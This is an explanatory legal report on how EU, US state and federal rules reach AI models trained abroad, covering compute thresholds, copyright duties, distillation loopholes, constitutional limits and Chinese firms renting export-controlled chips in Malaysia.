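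## The EU AI Act: rules that apply when a model reaches the market

The EU adopted its AI Act without waiting for an international minimum standard for training. The Act sets conditions for offering a model in the Union, and some of them cover work the developer did months earlier, possibly outside the EU.

### Who the Act covers

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, whether the provider is based in the Union or in a third country. The wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not mention where the model was trained. Providers of these models fall outside the Act only if their models never reach the Union market.

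A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials apply this definition and the Act's other key terms. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes roughly that much compute. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

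The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. Heron would still be the provider if it hired a contractor in country B to carry out the whole training run.

Placing on the market means making a model available in the Union for the first time. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the Act's definition of making available as supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The Commission's examples include downloads, cloud services, web interfaces and access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The Act therefore covers hosted models, which British copyright law on imported copies did not cover in the Getty case. If Heron kept its weights on a server in Texas and sold access in Germany, it would still be placing the model on the EU market.

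A provider from outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it launches a model there. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and answers requests from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The representative must resign and inform the Office if it believes the provider is breaking the rules.

### What providers must do

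Articles 53 to 55 contain the main duties. The most demanding ones apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this category, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less.

| Duty | Which providers | Exemption for open-source models |
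|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | All | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | All | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | All | No |
| Public summary of the training content | All | No |
| Representative in the Union | Those based outside it | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | Those with systemic-risk models | No |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Those with systemic-risk models | No |

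A developer can use the open-source exemption only if it publishes the weights under a free licence and does not charge for the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Duties that begin during training

Several of these duties require action long before launch. The technical documentation must describe the training process, data, compute and energy use, which a provider can hardly reconstruct afterwards without records. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the provider's obligations apply from that point through all later development.

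A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second, reaches this threshold in a little over two days. Developers book that much capacity months in advance, so they usually know before training starts that they will pass the threshold, and the two weeks begin when they know. In the notification, a provider may argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, but the heavier duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

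This duty does not depend on where the chips are. If Heron plans to sell the model in Germany, it has to notify the Commission whether it trains the model in Texas or Frankfurt. However, the Commission has to rely on Heron to report its plans and count its training operations.

The position is less clear if Heron has no plans for Europe when it trains. The Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, and the Commission describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". On that reading, a developer that decides to enter Europe a year after training has to notify the Commission only then. It can still evaluate the finished model and write the documentation, but it can no longer correct any failure to protect the weights or assess risks during the run. The GDPR has a similar gap for developers that train before they offer anything in Europe.

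### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many European companies fine-tune models that others trained abroad. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

Suppose Heron trained its model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a bank in Milan fine-tunes it with 10^23. The bank has used one six-hundredth of the original compute, far below the limit of one-third, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Heron keeps its figure secret, the limit is instead one-third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for any other, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The bank could then use only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of what it could have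 used had Heron published the figure.

The rule spares small companies a requirement they could not meet, because a bank cannot document a training run it never saw. It also leaves only Heron responsible for the original training. Under data protection law, by contrast, a company that deploys a model containing personal data has to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

### The copyright duty

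Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under this policy, the provider must identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining.

Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, says that any provider placing a model on the Union market should have a policy for complying with Union copyright law, wherever the copying for training takes place. Its stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining an advantage in the Union by applying lower copyright standards than the Union's own.

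The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, to follow other agreed machine-readable signals, and to reduce the risk that products built on their models generate infringing material. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still comply with the Act.

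Providers must also publish a summary of their training content using the European Commission's template. According to the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, the summary lists the large public datasets used, the provider's crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of the web domains scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

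Such a list would have helped Getty, but it helps owners of small websites much less. If Heron scraped 20 million domains, it would list two million of them, and a photographer whose site was among the other 18 million could only ask Heron whether it had scraped the site. The Commission recommends that providers answer such questions, but they don't have to.

The Act's copyright duties apply only to providers. Quintais points out that this excludes organisations that only scrape the web or compile datasets. Heron would still need its own copyright policy, but it could get its data from a supplier in country B that ignored the owners' reservations.

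### Can a recital extend copyright law abroad?

Recitals explain the articles of an EU law but lack the same legal force. *All AIs on the EU* (2025), an article published by the Copyright Society, notes that the extension to training abroad appears in recital 106 and not in Article 53. Quintais considers the recital non-binding and in conflict with the EU's copyright directive, which is territorial. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), he expects it to complicate enforcement and bring rights holders little benefit, and suggests that lawmakers could delete it. Meta and Google supported the project behind his paper, though he says he worked independently.

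The most thorough opposing argument is in *Rapport de mission sur la loi applicable* (Azzi and El Hage, 2025), a report to the CSPLA, which advises the French culture minister on copyright. Azzi and El Hage start from the same gap in Article 53, which does not distinguish between training inside and outside the Union, but they see no basis for reading that distinction into it. In their view, the recital merely confirms this. They add that the Court of Justice often relies on recitals to interpret the articles.

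Azzi and El Hage have the stronger case on the provider's duty to have a policy. EU law already makes access to the market depend on conduct abroad. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the EU's ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals could cover tests carried out outside the Union, if the company relied on the results to show that its product was safe for the EU market. A condition on how a developer gathered the data for a model it sells in Europe is fairly similar.

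This doesn't mean an author can sue over the foreign copying. The duty to have a copyright policy is owed to the public, and the AI Office enforces it with fines. Copyright gives private owners their own claims, and recital 106 doesn't specify which country's law governs them. Azzi and El Hage accept this. People involved in drafting the Act told them that nobody meant the recital as a rule for choosing the applicable law. Its text doesn't read like one either, because it refers to EU law as a whole, and a court would need the law of a particular country.

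Azzi and El Hage reach EU law by another route. They treat the copying and the model's later answers as a single process that takes value from the works and delivers it to users. When a wrong starts in one country and does its damage in another, such as a chemical leak that kills crops across a border, courts normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurs. For a model, they say, that place is the country where the provider markets it. This is practical because copies made for training may pass through servers in several countries that outsiders can't identify, whereas everyone can see where a company sells its model.

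They apply this reasoning even when no answer reproduces any of the work, but copying a novel is a complete act in itself, and courts ordinarily judge it under the copyright law of the country where it happens. Their approach would also subject one training run to the copyright law of every country where the model is on sale. The Munich judges in the Suno case treated training and output separately and applied a different country's law to each.

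Azzi and El Hage offer two fallbacks in case a French court decides that foreign law governs the copying:

- **Overriding mandatory rules.** A court may apply certain rules of its own country whatever law governs the case, because they protect an essential public interest. The owner's right to opt out of text and data mining could be such a rule for models on the French market.
- **Public policy.** A court may refuse to apply a foreign law whose result would shock its own legal order. A law that gives authors no way to object to training might qualify.

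Both are exceptions, and a court might hesitate to use them here, since the EU permits commercial training on any lawfully accessible work unless the owner has objected. EAPIL's *French Report on the Applicable Law to Generative AI Models* (2026) presents the findings to lawyers elsewhere in Europe. The report expresses only its two authors' views, and no court has yet adopted its main argument. The Court of Justice may not settle the matter in *Like Company v Google*.

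### The Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament affirmed, in its non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, that EU copyright law should apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place. Models that did not comply with that law would be "barred from being placed or made available on the EU market".

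The resolution is inconsistent about whether this requires new legislation. Its operative paragraph treats the result as a matter of interpreting the territoriality principle, with recital 106 as support. But one of its preliminary paragraphs calls for the principle to be "adapted", to the extent that EU and international law allow, which implies that the law does not already have the effect the Parliament wants.

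The Parliament also wants providers to publish an itemised list of every protected work they used. It asks the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that providers who fail to do so trained on the claimant's work. This would help authors more than a change in the applicable law alone. Under EU law without the presumption, Getty would still have had to prove copying, whereas the presumption would require a provider that kept its training data secret to prove that it didn't copy.

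A strict ban would hurt developers that obeyed the law where they trained. If Heron trained in Singapore on millions of lawfully accessed works and overlooked some European owners' reservations, it could lose the EU market. Paying for a licence afterwards might not help, because the Parliament does not want new licences to count as redress for past unauthorised use. Heron would then have to retrain the model or sell it elsewhere.

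The headings in the Commission's written reply list the paragraphs they answer, but none lists paragraph 16, which contains the demand about training abroad. The Commission restates the duty in Article 53(1)(c) without mentioning where the training takes place. On the presumption, it promises only to explore whether owners need further ways to get information. It is preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive, which is the most likely occasion for a change in the law.

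### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also keep a model for its own use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that the Act does not make clear whether it covers such models. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but its definition of putting an AI system into service includes a company's "own use".

The Commission's guidelines narrow the uncertainty by counting internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. Using a model in Texas to screen job applicants in Lyon would qualify. It is harder to classify the use of an unreleased model to write code and design experiments for Heron's next model, which Heron will sell in Europe. Someone could argue that this use is essential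 to the later product, or that it is research.

This case matters because developers have strong reasons to use their best models internally. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced that month in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal. Models used internally often have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems than the versions customers get.

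The Code of Practice partly covers unreleased models. Its signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they owe the AI Office a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Before that, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's procedures, and the company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper point out that a released model also produces evidence regulators can use, such as user complaints and outside research, while an internal model produces almost none. If the model also runs abroad, European officials may not know that it exists.

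### Models withheld from Europe

Some developers have kept models out of the EU or released them there late:

- Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information.
- Meta's cancelled Llama release, which it announced to the news site Axios in July 2024, was of a multimodal model, meaning one that handles images as well as text.
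- OpenAI opened its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU, Britain or Switzerland, and added them about three months later.

These cases show that developers will leave Europe out when its rules seem too uncertain, but they are weak evidence about the AI Act. All three happened before the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Axios reported that Meta's concern was training on European users' data under the GDPR. Britain and Switzerland also had to wait for Sora, though they have no AI Act.

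Such a withdrawal can be partial. Meta's licences for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models and for Llama 4 give no rights to people living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there, but Europeans may use products that others have built on the models. An American company can therefore sell an app built on Llama 4 in Paris, but a company based in Paris may not build one.

Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the Union market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. An American company that did this with a Meta model would need to summarise training data it has never seen, so it would depend on Meta's help.

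### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they govern how providers give officials access to a model, how the Commission appoints outside experts, and how a provider answers preliminary findings before any fine. Those steps take time, so the first few months are weak evidence of how strictly the Commission will treat training abroad.

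A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), its most important practical change is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the parts that matter most for offshore training, including the coverage of foreign providers, the definition of placing on the market, and Articles 51 to 55. Under a smaller change, the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general legal validity and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

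The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own models. Officials can now inspect business premises and seal records, but only in the Union. For the models themselves, the Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations. It could test Heron's finished model thoroughly, but it would depend largely on Heron's records to learn what happened in the Texas data centre.

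A foreign provider may also refuse to pay a fine, as Clearview apparently has with its GDPR fines, and a recall can't retrieve weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

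## American laws that follow the developer

Three American states regulate the company that trains a powerful model, wherever it does the training. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays some of its main duties until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in those states as well as the rest of the country.

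### Whom the state laws cover

The three laws share most of their definitions. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of such models exist so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

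A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. Heron therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by training through a new subsidiary that has no sales.

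New York's original test was easier to get around. The State Senate's earlier bill defined a large developer as one that had itself spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a group might have avoided the definition by dividing the spending between subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that a 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. But under the revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors and no sales has only the lighter duties, however large its training runs.

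The laws differ mainly in these respects:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required link to the state | None in the definitions | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Only for the duty to file a disclosure statement |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
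| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer without mentioning any place, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws. A training run in Texas or Abu Dhabi therefore counts the same as one in San José. Read literally, the law covers a developer in another country that has no customers, staff or servers in California.

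A court would probably not go that far. California courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended it to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's supreme court relied on this presumption in refusing to apply a California business statute to overtime that non-residents had worked in other states. Heron could argue that the presumption also excludes its training run in Texas. That argument looks weak if Heron sells its model in California, because the training only determines who has the duties, which are mostly to publish documents and send reports to a California agency. Crowell & Moring's lawyers think all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That reading is narrower than SB 53's wording, and a court would probably adopt something close to it.

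**New York.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The Act therefore applies if Heron trains in Abu Dhabi and sells subscriptions in Brooklyn, but not if Heron stays out of New York altogether.

A developer may have to do more than refuse New York customers to stay outside the Act. Researchers in Manhattan who design a model are arguably developing it partly in New York, even if every chip is overseas. Employees there might also be "operating" a model that runs on a server in Texas. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff doesn't count as deployment, but it does not define operating.

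**Illinois.** The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final one, follows California for most duties and requires no link to Illinois for them. From 2027, it also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. This duty has a territorial limit like New York's.

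### What the laws require of a run abroad

Californian law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that its models contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover several matters that arise before release, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must also follow the framework. If Heron's framework promises to keep its weights encrypted and Heron fails to do so in a data centre in country B, it may have violated Californian law.

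But Heron writes its own framework, and none of the three laws requires permission for a training run or limits its size. The fines are also low. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the large category. A developer would save little by going abroad to avoid these duties, and it would still have them if it sold its models in the three states.

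Finding out what happened during a training run abroad is harder. Kwon and Casper point out that California's SB 53 has no registration system to show officials which developers it covers, while New York requires large developers to register. Both states receive summaries of risk assessments, not the underlying test data. Illinois goes further by requiring that, from 2028, an independent auditor have access to all materials reasonably necessary to check compliance. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, but the provision does not exclude records from a foreign data centre.

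### Counting compute when the work is split

Under SB 53, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. Suppose Heron trains a model in country B with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tunes it in California with 3 × 10^25. Neither stage passes the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. Splitting the work across a border doesn't change the total if one company does all of it.

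The answer is less certain if Heron's subsidiary does the first stage. The model's total training compute is still 1.1 × 10^26, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The subsidiary used 8 × 10^25 and the Californian parent 3 × 10^25, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer. The definition of affiliates doesn't change this, because SB 53 uses it only in the revenue test.

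A court could avoid this result by finding that the parent initiated the subsidiary's training and used its compute, particularly if the parent ordered and paid for the run. The law is clearer in New York and Illinois, which both define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A parent and subsidiary that split a training run fit that description well. California could address this by adding affiliates' compute together, as it already does with their revenue.

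Without the requirement that the developer itself use the compute, a bank that downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tuned it with 10^23 might count as a frontier developer. The EU deals with the same problem through its one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes that fine-tuning should count toward a compute threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used for the original training, whether in one stage or several. The paper predates SB 53 and discusses a federal executive order that President Trump has since rescinded and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

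They derive the figure from a published formula relating compute to a language model's prediction error. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so they look for a 2% improvement to be confident it is real. In the formula, error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, which they round up to a 15% increase.

The two approaches can give different results for the same model. If Heron trains abroad with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes at home with 1.2 × 10^25, the fine-tuning is 13% of the original compute. SB 53 counts the fine-tuning, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, above the threshold. Under the 15% rule the fine-tuning would not count, and the total would stay at 9 × 10^25.

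SB 53's rule is safer for a legislature worried about split runs, because it counts every stage of training. The 15% rule would spare regulators from tracking the huge number of slightly modified models, but California already excludes most of these models by requiring that the developer itself use the compute. The derivation of the 15% figure is also weak for fine-tuning, because the formula describes general training on large amounts of text. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which additional training with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks.

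In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose Heron's subsidiary trains a teacher in B with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and never releases it. Heron then uses the teacher's outputs to train a student in California with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and sells the student.

The student is a new model, not a modification of the teacher, so the teacher's training compute probably doesn't count towards it. The student used 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so Heron can sell it without the transparency report required for a frontier model. It is unclear whether SB 53 also counts the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training material. The preamble to the EU AI Act expressly includes synthetic data generation in its count.

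The teacher is still a frontier model, and SB 53 applies to developers from the start of training. The subsidiary would therefore have to publish a framework and send California regular summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally, even if it never released the model. New York's Act would not cover the teacher if nobody developed, deployed or operated it in the state.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could cover every student whose teacher passed the threshold, or lower the threshold for students in proportion to the compute that distillation saves, which they estimate at up to tenfold. Either remedy would cover Heron's student, since a tenfold reduction lowers the threshold to 10^25.

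The tenfold figure is at the high end of their evidence. It relies partly on comparisons of size, such as a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller student may be less capable. In an experiment they cite that compared performance directly, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. That would put the threshold at 4 × 10^25, and Heron's student would fall below it. Covering students based on their teacher avoids choosing a number, but regulators would have to know that an unreleased teacher existed, possibly in another country.

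New York had adopted something like the first remedy. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write in *Beyond FLOPs* that the original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, and that a bill in Arizona takes the same approach. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, New York's amendments of March 2026 replaced this provision with California's wording. The change made the state laws more alike, but it removed the only provision that dealt directly with distillation.

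According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a definition covers a particular developer or model. Outsiders would struggle to verify this under a rule based on an unreleased teacher model, but they have the same problem with a compute count that only the developer has measured.

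### Can a state regulate training elsewhere?

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading recent case on state laws that affect production elsewhere concerns pig farming.

In 2018 Californian voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so most of the farms that would have to change were out of state. Two industry groups sued, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their case.

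The first of the producers' two arguments was that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected this argument. Many ordinary state laws have such effects, and a company that sells in several states normally has to obey the law of each.

The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate trade outweighed its benefits to California. The court rejected this argument by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed about why. Some thought that judges cannot weigh the welfare of pigs against costs to farmers, while others thought the producers had not alleged a large enough burden. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts may weigh burdens against benefits in a suitable case.

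The argument for applying *Ross* to AI is that California may set conditions on the sale of a model, including conditions on how the developer made it, just as it may for pork, and that a developer that dislikes the conditions can sell elsewhere. A law like SB 53 is easier to defend than Proposition 12 in two respects. Farmers had to rebuild their barns, while developers mostly have to write and publish documents. California's interest is also more concrete, because a dangerous model could injure people in the state, whereas much of the case for Proposition 12 was moral.

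The main argument against applying *Ross* to SB 53 is that Proposition 12 covered only sales in California, while SB 53 has no such limit. The Court in *Ross* distinguished Proposition 12 from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A duty to publish a transparency report before offering a model to Californians is similar to Proposition 12, but a duty to report on the internal use of a model that a company trained in Texas and uses only there is much less so.

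An older case about art sales supports this objection. A California law entitled artists to 5% of the resale price of their work whenever the seller lived in the state, even if the sale took place in New York. Like SB 53, that law followed the person. In 2015, the federal appeals court that covers California struck down the part about sales outside the state, in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's*. The court relied on precedents that *Ross* later narrowed, so a judge today might decide differently, but a developer would cite the case.

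New York's law covers only models with a link to the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit may help the law withstand legal challenges. California could add a similar limit without losing much coverage, since almost every developer it wants to regulate offers models in the state.

Stricter laws would be harder to defend against the second argument in *Ross*. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, though the producers said this was impractical because cuts from one pig go to many states. A developer can't apply the standard to only part of a model in the same way. If one state required a particular safety procedure during training and another prohibited it, no single training run could satisfy both. The current laws avoid this conflict because they are nearly identical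 and leave the content of the framework to the developer.

State laws that reach training runs in other countries may face a stricter test than the one in *Ross*, which concerned pork from other American states, because courts examine state burdens on foreign trade more strictly. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian county's tax on Japanese shipping containers, partly because it could prevent the United States from speaking with one voice in foreign trade. A publication duty is much less likely to cause a diplomatic dispute than a tax on foreign property, but a state ban on models trained in a particular country might well cause one.

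### The federal bills

Congress has express power over foreign as well as interstate trade, so a federal law would avoid most of these questions. Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI publication Transformer (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

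Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Because the requirement depends on release, training in Abu Dhabi would not help a developer that wanted to sell in the United States. The regulator could also ask for records of the training run, which a developer seeking approval would have reason to supply. The rule would have less effect on a model that stays inside the company, such as the unreleased teacher in the distillation example. It would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that published its weights online.

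The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This would affect training itself, because a developer could break such a limit without releasing anything. It would also give developers a much stronger reason to go abroad than the state laws do, because a company that has to slow down may lose its lead over competitors, while publishing a framework takes some staff time.

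The effect on a training run abroad would depend on what the limit covers. If it applied to training in the United States, Heron could avoid it by renting chips in B. If it applied to American companies and the companies they control, Heron would have to move its ownership as well. Congress would need to make that broader reach clear, since federal courts presume that American statutes apply only within the United States unless the text shows otherwise. A foreign developer training abroad with no American parent would be outside the limit either way, and the government could only keep its models off the American market.

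Two other parts of the draft depend less on where a model is trained. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and an evaluator in a San Francisco office could follow a training run abroad if the company's staff in that office directed it. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Someone injured in Ohio would not have to show where the developer trained the model. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, giving Congress and developers time to adjust.

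Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. *The Frontier Act*, from Trahan's office, defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model or started to. The revision may have changed this wording, but it shows how a federal law can cover a developer wherever its chips are. A company in Hangzhou that sells access to its frontier model in Chicago takes part in foreign commerce, so the definition would apply to it even if it had trained the model entirely in China.

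## Chinese developers renting American chips abroad

Chinese developers can't freely buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, because the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Until November 2026 they could rent the same chips in Malaysia, and large developers did so to train models that they then offered in China and elsewhere. This is the best-documented case of companies training abroad because of a law, although the law was American, not Chinese.

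### Renting instead of buying

American export rules cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States. They also cover advanced chips that the manufacturer TSMC makes in Taiwan, because it uses American technology to make them. But they did not cover renting a chip over a network. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the rules, concluded that they did not apply to supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreign customers who used software on an American server but couldn't download it.

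A Malaysian company could buy restricted chips, install them in Johor and sell time on them to a developer in Beijing. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. A year later the Wall Street Journal described giant data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*.

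A developer has to send its training data to the rented chips and bring the finished weights back. Both can travel over the network, but a large collection of images and video takes a long time to send. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, and the engineers planned to bring the trained model home. The weights are easier to move because they fit on one small drive. Chinese law restricts sending personal data out of the country, so a developer may have to leave some data out of the training run abroad and do part of the fine-tuning in China.

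The best-known supplier of rented chips is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts the Nvidia sales linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, at more than $7 billion. At $35,000 a chip, including its share of the server, $7 billion would buy about 200,000 chips, twice as many as OpenAI had in Abilene at the end of 2025.

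Operators thought that renting out chips in Malaysia was a lawful way around the export ban. Sending the chips on to China without a licence would have broken the ban, and American officials suspect Megaspeed of also doing that. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore law enforcement. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia.

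### How the licence rules changed

The first controls, in October 2022, applied to chips going to China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could still buy them. From 17 November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to buyers outside China if they or their ultimate parent had headquarters in Macau or a country in Group D:5. Group D:5 is the American list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed a licence, but a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

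In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. The rule would therefore have regulated trained models as well as chips. Cloud providers would have had to ask whether a customer planned to export the trained model and apply for a licence if needed. A provider that failed to do so could have been liable for aiding a violation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

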